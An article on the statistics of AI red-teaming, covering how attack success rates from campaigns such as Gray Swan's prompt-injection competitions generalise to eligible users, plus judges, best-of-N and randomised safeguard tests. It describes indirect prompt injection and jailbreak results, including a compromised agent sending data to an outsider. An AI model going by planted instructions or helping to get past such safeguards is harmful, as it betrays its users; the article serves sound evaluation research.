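# From red-team sample to eligible users: when AI red-teaming results generalise

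## Red-teaming campaigns and the two questions asked of their results

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system to learn how it fails. The term comes from war games, where a "red team" plays the enemy, and computer-security specialists used it before AI researchers did. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes the definition in a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In a red-teaming campaign, people or programs try to make a system misbehave, and the organisers record the results. After a December 2024 workshop on AI testing, CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, observed that people often treat such results as a guarantee about the system.

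The results of one large campaign can be read in two very different ways. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition in which participants tried to make AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with tools such as an email account or a code editor) act against their users. Participants played outsiders who plant instructions in an email, file or webpage that the agent will read, an attack called indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

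The 0.5% means, at the least, that these testers got past Claude Opus 4.5 about once in every 200 attempts on these scenarios in these weeks. Many readers will also take it as a claim about the product, namely that one planted instruction in 200 will get past Claude Opus 4.5 for anyone who uses it, whatever the task. Careful counting and a sound definition of success are enough to support the first claim, but the second also requires some reason to think that the competition resembled ordinary use in whatever affects the rate.

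Dziemian and colleagues decline to make that statement. They warn against reading the absolute rates as measures of security in real deployment, because participants spread their effort unevenly. But they call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are within a single turn, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, and real attackers seldom know so much. This reasoning only partly supports an upper bound. The extra information raises the rate, but the rate is also an average over novices and experts, so it might well be higher for a population made up entirely of experts.

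### What a campaign samples

A campaign consists of testers, prompts, settings and a judge. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI plans one. The company picks the testers, decides which version of the system they can access, and gives them an interface and instructions. With each decision, it selects a few cases from a much larger number of possible ones.

The testers in the Gray Swan competition were people who volunteered to compete for a share of $40,000. The company relaunched its contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*), and the larger prizes may attract different people. Microsoft recruits through partner universities, researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar, 2026, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). OpenAI prioritised natural science and cybersecurity when it tested GPT-4,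 and misinformation and bias when it tested the image generator DALL-E 3.

Prompts are the inputs that testers send. Nobody can list all the prompts a system will receive, so a campaign covers only a small fraction of them, and the organisers influence which ones by choosing the goals. The competition had 41 scenarios: 18 with everyday tools such as shopping or home automation, 15 in coding, and 8 in which the agent operated a screen and mouse. The reported rates cover 37 of them. Attempts succeeded 4.8% of the time in the everyday-tool scenarios and 2.5% in coding, so a different mix of scenarios would have given a different overall rate.

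The setting consists of the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the tools, the interface and the safeguards around the model. Most models in the competition ran with "thinking", the reasoning a model produces before it answers, switched off, so a customer who leaves it on uses the model in a setting that the competition mostly did not include. Campaigns before release have a similar problem. Ahmad and colleagues note that a version without its safeguards does not represent the safety of the released product, and that even a version with them may lack the monitoring and enforcement that operate after release.

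The judge is the person or program that decides whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. It is more a measuring instrument than a sample. In most of the Gray Swan scenarios, an attack had to pass two judges. A program checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action, and a second judge scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on whether it concealed what had happened. The organisers set the pass mark at 7 based on earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. A different pass mark would have produced a different success rate from the same conversations.

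This sampling matters once someone publishes a rate or compares two, but not when a campaign only looks for examples of bad behaviour without trying to count how common it is. *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a 2026 paper on attack success rates, points out that much red teaming is of this second kind and serves as an "existence proof". A single harmful response proves that the system can produce one, whoever obtained it. But as CSET stresses, a campaign that finds no weakness has not shown that none exists.

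### Study, eligible and target populations

The study population is the set of testers, prompts and settings that a campaign included. The eligible population is wider and consists of all the users and contexts of use that the system's access rules allow. The target population is the population a claim is about. A company that writes "our users are safe" is making a claim about the eligible population. A police force worried about criminals with stolen accounts has a different target, since the access rules exclude those people. In the Gray Swan competition, the attackers played outsiders, so eligible users matter mainly through the tasks they give their agents and the tools they connect.

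Access rules differ widely. Several of the 13 models, including Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, have weights that anyone can download. The eligible population for such a model is roughly everyone with suitable hardware, and the settings include any safeguards the user adds, or none. A company that runs its model on its own servers can restrict both the population and the settings. In 2026 the leading developers began setting these restrictions person by person, a strategy that Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls selective access.

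According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but it relaxes the blocking for customers it has vetted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers, none of them open to people on the free plan. Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier, while the other two are restricted to organisations and have default limits of 75 and 25 approved users. OpenAI's comparable programme, Daybreak, requires individual applicants to be adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and a physical security key. On GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI reduces refusals only for organisations in the upper tier, Daybreak Red.

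Under rules like these, the users of GPT-6.2 Astra include at least two populations using the same model in different settings. A success rate from vetted penetration testers, for whom the model refuses less, describes that group but may be badly misleading about other users.

The eligible population can also change while the model stays the same. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the Trump administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI now lists the model for general use. Anthropic expanded access to Claude Mythos Preview from about 50 partner organisations to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). A campaign that drew its testers from the original 50 could have covered nearly everyone eligible in April but only a minority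 by the summer, even though its results remained correct.

### Effects inside the campaign and across a population

Campaigns often test whether something, such as a new safeguard, works. CSET suggests that an exercise meant to test a model's defences should perhaps always include an undefended version for comparison. This comparison addresses a causal question: how much does the safeguard change what attackers achieve?

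Statisticians frame such questions in terms of potential outcomes. For one attempt, by one tester with one prompt in one setting, let Y(1) be the result with the safeguard on and Y(0) the result with it off, where 1 is a successful attack and 0 is a failure. The safeguard's effect on that attempt is Y(1) − Y(0). This equals −1 if the safeguard stops an attack that would otherwise have worked, and 0 if it makes no difference.

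Each attempt happens only once, with the safeguard either on or off, so one of the two numbers is always unknown. Sending the same prompt to both versions is of limited help. Models answer with some randomness, and when Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. A tester who met a refusal would also have written a different next prompt. Researchers therefore estimate averages.

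Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, distinguish two such averages. In the notation below, E stands for an average and S = 1 marks the units that took part in the study:

- Within-sample effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 1], the average effect among the units studied.
- Population effect: E[Y(1) − Y(0)], the average effect over the whole target population.

The within-sample effect and the population effect can both be correct and still differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safeguard cuts the success rate of skilled attackers from 30% to 10%, a drop of 20 percentage points, and that of everyone else from 3% to 1%, a drop of 2 points. If half the testers in a campaign are skilled, the within-sample effect is a drop of 11 points. If only one eligible user in 100 is skilled, the population effect is a drop of about 2.2 points,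 a fifth as large.

According to Degtiar and Rose, the gap arises when people differ in their chance of entering the study, the effect differs between people, and these two differences are related. In the example, skilled attackers are both more likely to take part and more affected by the safeguard. Skill is therefore an effect modifier, a characteristic that changes the size of an effect. If the safeguard had lowered everyone's success rate by the same number of percentage points, the mix of testers would have changed the success rates but not the effect. A rate reported on its own, such as the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, is a level rather than an effect, and its meaning depends on what the organisers divided by.

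### Internal and external validity

The older names for these two questions are internal and external validity, which Campbell and Stanley distinguished in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, a 1963 chapter. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment, and not something else, produced the difference observed in the study. External validity concerns how far the finding extends. *External validity*, a teaching slide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), credits Campbell and Stanley with asking to which populations, treatments and measurements an effect generalises. For Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), external validity concerns whether a cause still has its effect when the people, setting, treatment or outcome measure changes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) applies both ideas to AI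 trials and recommends that each study state the population, task, context and AI implementation for which its findings should hold.

In the Gray Swan competition, the question of internal validity is whether the models themselves caused the seventeen-fold gap in attack success rate between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, or whether Gemini happened to face better attackers. The organisers hid the models' names and effectively randomised which one each participant saw first. Most models drew between 130 and 160 different attackers, and Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between that number and the success rate. However, participants could switch models whenever they liked and use what they had learned on the next one. Gemini also ran with thinking on and Claude with it off, but this difference probably does not explain the gap. When the researchers replayed a fixed set of attacks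 on one model, Kimi K2, in both modes, thinking lowered the success rate from 35% to 30%, so the comparison may if anything have favoured Gemini. The ranking looks fairly solid, but the evidence for it has little bearing on whether 0.5% is the right figure for an office that lets Claude read its email.

Improving one kind of validity can damage the other. Shadish and colleagues say the best-known case is the randomised experiment, which often helps internal validity but hampers external validity. An organiser who assigns testers to models and fixes their tasks gets a cleaner comparison, but no customer works under those conditions.

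Degtiar and Rose define two tasks within external validity. Generalisation means applying a result from a sample to a population that contains it, and transport means applying a result to a population at least partly outside the one studied. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) illustrates transport with a respiratory therapy that doctors test in a city's hospitals and then consider for a rural region, where patients' ages and air quality differ.

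In red teaming, inferring from some of Anthropic's ordinary subscribers to all of them is generalisation. Inferring from vetted professionals with relaxed safeguards to those subscribers is transport, and so is inferring from a model with thinking off to the same model with thinking on. A broader sample of subscribers helps the organisers draw conclusions about all subscribers, but adding more vetted professionals does not, unless the organisers know how the two groups differ and how much the differences matter.

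In red teaming, the system's responses help determine which prompts enter the sample and which of those are judged, so a change to the model alters the sample as well as the outcomes. Medical trials mostly avoid this problem because patients enrol before they respond to the drug, although those with severe side effects may drop out and make the final data look too favourable. A red-teamer reads each response before choosing the next prompt. In the Gray Swan competition, participants also saw what the agent had done before deciding whether to request a judgement, and they requested one on 67,634 of their 271,588 attempts.

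## What quantity an attack success rate estimates

Participants in the Gray Swan competition made 8,648 successful attacks, which were 3.2% of all their attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 they submitted for judgement. The first rate is the chance that an attempt works, and the second is the chance that it works when the attacker thinks it has. The two may not generalise in the same way, because novices who misjudge their own attacks would lower the second rate without necessarily changing the first. Someone has to decide which rate they mean before asking whether "the success rate" holds for eligible users. Statisticians call this choice the estimand, the exact quantity in a population that a study tries to estimate.

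*Comparison requires valid measurement* argues that red-teamers often compare attack success rates that measure different things. It likens this to judging which of two drugs is better by comparing survival after three years on one with survival after two years on the other, a mistake medical researchers rarely make.

### The threat model behind a rate

In the Microsoft framework, a success rate estimates something definite only once the researchers have written down a threat model. It states the success criteria (which responses count as undesirable behaviour), the distribution of goals (which harmful requests matter, and how often each comes up) and the conditions (what the attacker knows, can use and may do). The simplest estimand is then

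α = Pr[s(L(P), P) = 1], with P drawn from the goal distribution.

Here P is a harmful request, L(P) is the system's response to it, and s equals 1 if that response meets the success criteria. So α is a probability in a population of requests.

A campaign estimates α indirectly, using a finite list of requests in place of the goal distribution and a judge in place of the criteria. The measured rate is the share of requests on the list for which the judge records a success. Even without sampling error, this rate can differ from α because the list misrepresents the goal distribution or the judge misapplies the criteria.

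Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate AI companies' usage policies and reported success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although OpenAI's policy prohibited such uses. The Microsoft team compared the ten political requests with that policy and judged that complying would clearly break it in one case and clearly not in two, with the other seven borderline. Several of the ten asked only whether the model was able to do something. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence that the model breaks the policy.

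Test conditions can matter even more than the list. VentureBeat reported two results from the safety report Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, prompt injection failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. These results estimate different quantities, not a single attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.6.

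### One attempt or many

Despite its name, an attack success rate in the research literature is often a share of goals rather than of attacks. Researchers try each goal several times and count it as achieved if any try works. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

A request with a 1% chance of success on each try (p = 0.01) has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries (K = 392). Huang and colleagues compared their own attack method with an older one on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. But they generated 392 responses per request with their own method and picked the most promising, while they generated only one with the older method. The older method may still be worse, but these two rates are not enough to show that.

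The Microsoft team then tested repetition without any attack method. They sent Chu and colleagues' 160 requests, unaltered, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, with output randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Chu and colleagues had reported 31% for a single try of the same requests on that model, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods given about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is hard to interpret. Still, most of the 17 methods had scored below 60%, less than plain repetition.

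The formula holds for one goal at a time, and using it with a p averaged across goals can give a very inaccurate result. Suppose a campaign has two goals, one impossible and one with a 2% chance of success per try. The average p is 1%, for which the formula predicts a 98% success rate after 392 tries at each goal. The actual rate would be about 50%, because only the second goal can be achieved, and it almost certainly would be by then.

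Published figures show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a Gray Swan benchmark of "very strong" attacks, which succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every goal had the same 4.7% chance and attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some goals must be much harder than others, or the attempts must resemble each other. (The same model's 0.5% in the public competition averages over everything participants tried, good or bad.)

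Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this spread by assuming that success chances vary across goals according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of goals still unbroken after N tries then shrinks roughly as N^(−a), far more slowly than the exponential decline that a single shared p would produce. The exponent a depends on how many goals have a success chance close to zero. Using 100 tries per goal, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Putting each goal's observed rate into the simple formula gave an average error of 12 points, partly because the formula then treats any goal with no success in the first 100 tries as impossible.

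Feng and colleagues also found that the ranking of attack methods can depend on the number of tries, N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one method did worse than another on a single try but had overtaken it by 15 tries. Their model assumes that tries are independent, which suits automated attacks better than human testers, who learn from each refusal.

Developers do not agree on how many attempts an attack success rate should cover. According to a 2026 VentureBeat comparison, Anthropic reports rates for Claude Opus 4.8 at 1, 10 and 100 attempts on one benchmark and at 1 and 200 elsewhere. OpenAI reports a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google publishes no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3. A customer cannot rank the three companies' models from what they publish.

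### A fixed list of goals or a population of them

Even when the number of tries is fixed, an attack success rate can describe either the goals on the list or all goals of that kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws this distinction for ordinary AI benchmarks. It defines benchmark accuracy as performance on a fixed set of items and generalised accuracy as performance on all potential items similar to those in the set.

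The success rate on a fixed list of goals and the rate across a larger population of goals can have the same best estimate but very different uncertainty. Suppose attacks on a model always succeed for 50 of 100 goals and never for the other 50. Rerunning the test gives 50% every time, so the rate for the fixed list has no uncertainty. But if the 100 goals are a random sample from a larger population, the 95% confidence interval for the population's rate runs from about 40% to 60%. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks. According to NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

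Red-teaming campaigns are especially prone to this problem because they usually have many attempts and few goals. If all the attempts in the Gray Swan competition are treated as independent, the 3.2% rate has a margin of error below 0.1 percentage points. But for a claim about agent tasks in general, the effective sample size is closer to 37, the number of scenarios behind the reported rates, so the margin of error is probably many times larger. Even that larger margin of error applies only to scenarios like those the organisers wrote.

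### Errors by the judge

Let the judge's true positive rate (TPR) be the share of real successes it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. When each goal gets one try, the expected value of the measured rate is

E[measured rate] = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

*Comparison requires valid measurement* describes two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 0.5. The judge is right 80% of the time on each, yet system A scores 0.46 on average and system B scores 0.60, because the judge misses more successful attacks on A and counts more failed attacks as successes on B. The figures imply a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.76 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.16 on A, against 0.90 and 0.30 on B. A reader who knows both rates can calculate the true success rate as (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR), which gives 0.5 for each system.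 Few jailbreaking studies report the judge's error rates separately for each model, so readers usually cannot make this correction.

False positives distort the measured rate most when real successes are rare. If the true rate α is 0.5% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but also marks 1% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate. Scoring each goal by the best of many responses increases the error. With 392 responses per goal and independent errors, a 1% false positive rate would produce at least one false success on 98% of goals, even if every attack failed.

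Judges differ a good deal in practice. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same responses. On 520 responses from Llama 3, the success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another, while the first author's labels gave 5.0%. These two judges also disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. The first rated Llama 2 as more vulnerable, though not by a statistically reliable margin, and the second rated Llama 3 as more vulnerable. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses from both models, but the 112 they disputed included 39 of the 48 that the first author had labelled as successes.

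Not all of this is error in the formula's sense. The judge that produced the 7.7% figure often made a clear mistake, flagging refusals because they mentioned bombs or weapons. Other judges gave different verdicts on whether an absurd fake news story is harmful, which is a difference in the success criteria. A judge with different criteria may accurately measure a different estimand, and no error correction will turn its result into the one the researchers wanted. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 23 give no definition of harm and only five develop their own. For much of this literature, it is therefore hard to tell whether judges disagree because of error or because their criteria differ.

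### The average user, the one who succeeds, and the harm done

The estimands so far concern requests, but decisions about a product usually concern people, for whom there are three candidate estimands. Suppose there are n users, user i has probability pᵢ of getting past the safeguards in some period, and a success by that user does harm hᵢ.

- Average over users: (1/n) Σ pᵢ
- Chance that at least one succeeds: 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ), if users act independently
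- Expected harm: Σ pᵢhᵢ

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply the second formula to individual queries and call the result aggregate risk.

Two systems can have similar average attack success rates but very different expected harm. Suppose each has 1,000 users. On system A, every user has a 0.1% chance of success, and a success does one unit of harm. On system B, one expert has a 90% chance of success and nobody else can succeed, but a success by that expert does 50 units of harm.

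| Quantity | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 0.10% | 0.09% |
| Chance that at least one succeeds | 63% | 90% |
| Expected harm | 1 unit | 45 units |

B is slightly safer by the average but more dangerous by both of the other measures. A campaign that happened to leave out the expert would have found no problem with B.

The average is useful for decisions where incidents are frequent and each one is tolerable. Multiplying it by the number of users gives the expected number of users whose attacks succeed, which a company needs to know when deciding how many people should handle reports. The average is also a reasonable basis for choosing between two customer-service assistants whose worst failure is an embarrassing reply.

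The chance of at least one success matters when a single success would be intolerable, such as when a model might help someone make a chemical weapon. Jones and colleagues focus on this quantity because, for such risks, "even a single failure can be catastrophic". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly advises against deploying an agent if prompt injection could make it do irreversible damage, even after 6,000 injection attempts have failed, because a more sophisticated attacker might still succeed. However, the chance of at least one success approaches 100% for almost any system with enough users. It then can't be used to tell which of two systems is safer, and the number of successes or the harm they do becomes more informative.

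Expected harm is needed when a safeguard changes how severe failures are as well as how often they happen. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of compromised agents on a seven-level scale, according to whether the action was reversible, reached other people or gave someone new access. With GPT-4o mini, one defence lowered the success rate from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes in the two most severe levels rose from one to three. With so few severe episodes, that rise could easily be chance. Another defence lowered the rate from 40% to 0%, but in one episode the agent still sent something to an outsider through a tool that the benchmark's success check did not cover. This episode is stronger evidence because the benchmark recorded a harmful action as a successful defence.

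Expected harm is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Owiredu-Ashley's levels are ranks, so level 6 is not necessarily twice as bad as level 3, and someone has to decide how much weight each level gets. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) uses four levels that combine the severity of a response with the likelihood of real-world harm, and that likelihood depends on who is asking. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) scores the likelihood of harm for a particular user separately from severity. Its example of near-certain harm is advising someone with no income to take on major debt, but the same advice might do a wealthy user little damage. Average harm therefore depends on the mix of users, even if the model gives everyone identical answers.

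### Red teaming as a source of existence proofs

Many red-teamers would object that they never set out to estimate any of this. They would say their job is to find failures so that developers can fix them, and that a representative sample of users would waste money because most users would find nothing. This is a good argument, because an organiser who wants to discover flaws should recruit the most skilled attackers available, direct them to the most likely weaknesses and let them follow up whatever works. Each of these choices improves the search, even though it biases the success rate.

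There is also a case against using red teaming for grading. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) cite Wood and Duggan's earlier argument that red teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities. CSET similarly holds that current red teaming provides a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions, not a quantifiable result about risk. The Microsoft team is more hopeful about quantifying results, provided that the organisers design the campaign around a stated threat model.

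One real success shows that α is above zero for any population that includes that request under those conditions. It is enough to refute the claim that the system never behaves that way, and often enough to justify delaying a release or repairing a safeguard. Dziemian (2026), announcing the Gray Swan results, wrote that "No model was immune", which holds however unusual the 464 participants were, provided the judge was right about at least one success per model. The finding applies to eligible users only if they can reach the same conditions, and ordinary subscribers cannot if the tester had relaxed safeguards.

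Existence proofs cannot support quantitative claims, such as how common a failure is, which of two models is safer, or whether a repair reduced the overall risk. The number of flaws found cannot support these claims either, because it depends on how hard people looked and where. In one of the six campaigns that Feffer and colleagues examined, testers under time pressure kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to elicit. A long list of failures from such a campaign may reflect many different weaknesses or a single weakness that everyone found.

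Feffer and colleagues propose that organisers state beforehand whether they want to illustrate a handful of vulnerabilities, look for a broad range of them, or assess the risk of a specific one. Only the third aim requires an estimand and a sample that represents a population. Organisers who choose one of the other aims but publish a percentage encourage readers to mistake it for a risk estimate.

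## What random assignment inside a campaign establishes

To find out whether a new safeguard works, a developer can randomly assign testers to attack the system with or without it. The difference between the two groups' success rates then estimates the safeguard's average effect among the testers who took part (the within-sample effect), even if the developer handpicked them all.

It holds because the draw comes after the recruitment. Whatever makes the recruits unusual, such as talent, free time or a liking for prize money, the draw spreads it over both groups. In the notation of potential outcomes, let T be 1 for testers who face the safeguard and 0 for the others. A tester's potential outcomes Y(1) and Y(0) have no influence on the draw, so those who face the safeguard are on average typical of everyone in the campaign:

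E[Y | T = 1, S = 1] = E[Y(1) | S = 1]

The same goes for the other group and Y(0), and the difference between the two is the within-sample effect, E[Y(1) − Y(0) | S = 1]. This effect is conditional on S = 1 (being in the study), so organisers have to add an assumption to say something about anyone else.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer recruits 300 experienced testers and 100 novices. The developer randomly assigns half of each group to use the system with the safeguard and the other half to use it without. Each participant has one afternoon to attempt one goal, and the developer records who succeeds.

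| Testers | Number | Success without safeguard | Success with safeguard | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 300 | 60% | 40% | −20 points |
| Novices | 100 | 20% | 5% | −15 points |
| All | 400 | 50% | 31.25% | −18.75 points |

Five per cent of 50 novices is 2.5 people, so the rates are averages over many imagined repetitions. The bottom row weights the experienced testers at three quarters, their share of the campaign.

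The standard error of the effect is about 5.7 points among the experienced testers and 6.4 among the novices. Combining the two with the same weights gives

√(0.75² × 5.7² + 0.25² × 6.4²) ≈ 4.5 points

and a 95% confidence interval from about −28 to −10. If the developer had shuffled all 400 people together and ignored experience, the standard error would have been about 4.8 points, because one group might by chance have received more of the experienced testers.

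The standard error reflects chance in the random assignment and in the results, but not how the developer found the testers. Recruiting 4,000 people in the same way would cut the standard error to about 1.4 points, but it wouldn't make the testers any more like the eligible users. Random assignment supports the claim that the safeguard caused the difference, but only among these 400 people.

### A campaign that assigned testers at random

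In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues describe an early campaign of this kind at Anthropic. They recruited 324 US crowdworkers, mostly through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and randomly assigned them to a plain language model or to one with a safety intervention. The interventions were a prompt with 14 examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and rejection sampling, in which the system writes 16 responses and a scoring model discards the more harmful ones. Testers did not know which model they had, so their expectations about it could not bias their ratings of their own success.

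By those ratings, rejection sampling made the model hardest to attack, and the prompt made no discernible difference. The same team had earlier found the prompt effective on a fixed list of test prompts. This contrast is a good argument for experiments with live attackers, who, unlike a fixed list, can adapt.

The experiment also had weaknesses that random assignment does not fix. When reviewers rated a sample of the conversations, they often disagreed about which attacks had succeeded. Errors that are equally common in both groups only shrink the measured effect. A judge who recognises 90% of successes and counts 10% of failures as successes would turn the −18.75 points of the worked example into −15. But error rates may differ between the groups, as they did for the two equally vulnerable systems described earlier. Ganguli and colleagues observed that rejection sampling tended to produce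 evasive answers, which a judge may find harder to classify than a plain refusal.

Another weakness is that not all the models were available from the start. Rejection sampling relies on a scoring model, which the researchers trained on attacks against the largest prompted model. This is why the prompted model received 17,739 of the campaign's 38,961 attacks. At least some of these attacks must have come before the rejection-sampling model existed, when testers could not have been assigned to it. If testers improved with practice, the later models faced better attackers, which probably makes rejection sampling look weaker than it was.

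About 50 people made roughly 80% of the 38,961 attacks. The main results held after adjusting for unusually prolific and unusually effective testers, but the evidence still comes from far fewer independent sources than there were attacks.

### Comparisons that testers choose for themselves

Now suppose the 400 testers in the worked example choose their own system. The developer pays more for breaking the one with the safeguard, so 240 of the experienced testers pick it but only 20 of the novices do. On average, 97 of these 260 people succeed, as do 52 of the 140 who chose the other system. Both rates are 37%, so the safeguard appears useless even though it protects against each kind of tester as well as before.

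A developer who had recorded testers' experience could correct the comparison by looking at experienced testers and novices separately. This would not work if the choice had depended on something nobody recorded, such as persistence.

Many published comparisons from red-teaming competitions are of this self-chosen kind. The Agent Red Teaming Challenge, which Gray Swan ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025, drew almost 2,000 participants and about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. Its 44 scenarios were released in four waves, and a $171,800 prize pool rewarded the number and speed of successful attacks, among other things. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports success rates per user session of 5.7% for direct attacks, in which the participant chats with the agent, 27.1% for indirect prompt injection, and 12.7% overall. The more than 62,000 successes were about 3.4% of all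 attempts.

Attacks that planted an instruction were almost five times as likely to work, but the organisers encouraged participants to try both direct and indirect attacks and did not assign either, so better attackers may have favoured one of them. The goals differed too. One of the four categories of misbehaviour, in which the agent adopts an objective that conflicts with its guidelines, has no indirect rate. That gap cannot explain the result, because indirect attacks did better in each of the other three categories, by factors of roughly three to nine. A difference this large and consistent probably reflects a real weakness in the agents, but nobody knows how much of the 21.4-point difference would remain if the same people pursued the same goals by a randomly assigned route.

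The comparison between models has a similar problem. OpenAI's o3 joined the Challenge late, after participants had had time to practise and to collect attacks that worked on other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks against o3. A fairer comparison would use only the period when all the models were available.

GPT-5.1 joined the 2026 competition for the second of two main waves, and its published rate covers only that wave. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, which suggests that participants did not become much more effective over time. Joining late may therefore have mattered less for GPT-5.1 than for o3.

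Automated attackers allow tighter control because a program, unlike a person, can start afresh under each condition. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave one attacker model 45 sets of instructions and launched 22,500 attacks on five target models, using the same attack method and judge throughout. They made the sets by rewriting five real templates for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. Every template appears at every level, so the comparison between levels is controlled. The vaguest and the most specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between.

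Feffer and colleagues also found higher success rates for instructions that contained examples and lower rates for instructions that defined harm. But a controlled experiment can isolate the effects only of factors that the researchers vary themselves, and these features came with the five templates, which differ from each other in many ways.

### What can go wrong after the draw

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average at the start. Events during the campaign can undo this, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists several that are particularly likely in AI studies.

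Random assignment can give a misleading comparison if testers share attacks. The definitions of Y(1) and Y(0) assume that a tester's result doesn't depend on which systems other people face. This is false if someone who has beaten the safeguard passes the method to a friend in the other group. Sharing is unlikely to help both groups equally. In the 2026 competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, while none of those that had beaten Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If safeguards follow the same pattern, sharing mostly helps testers in the group without the safeguard, which makes the safeguard look better than it is.

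Organisers can prevent this by assigning whole teams, so that people who talk to each other test the same system. Assigning teams makes the estimate less precise. If the testers in the worked example were in teams of ten, and results within a team had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would rise from 4.5 to about 6.3 points.

Model updates do the most harm when they reach only one group. If an update reaches both groups on the same day, they remain comparable, but the result becomes an average over two models. A developer who patches the safeguard each time someone gets past it measures a series of safeguards, perhaps none of which customers will get. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for the length of the study.

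Dropout can bias the result even if the developer does everything right. Suppose 30 of the 50 novices who face the safeguard get bored with refusals and leave without succeeding. If their failures aren't counted, the success rate with the safeguard is about 37% instead of 31%, and the apparent effect shrinks from 18.75 points to about 13.

The usual remedy for dropout is to compare all participants by the group they were assigned to, and to count those who left without a successful attack as failures. This estimates the intention-to-treat effect. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* distinguishes it from the per-protocol effect, which is the effect if everyone had followed their assignment, here by attacking for the whole afternoon. The intention-to-treat effect is often more useful in red teaming, because discouraging attackers is part of what a safeguard does. But a volunteer probably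 gives up sooner than a criminal with money at stake, so this part of the effect may not carry over to the attackers who matter most.

### Two sources of error

Imai, King and Stuart (2008), in *Misunderstandings between experimentalists and observationalists about causal inference*, combine the internal and external problems in one equation. If D is the difference in success rates that a study observes, the error in using D to estimate the population effect is

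population effect − D = (population effect − within-sample effect) + (within-sample effect − D)

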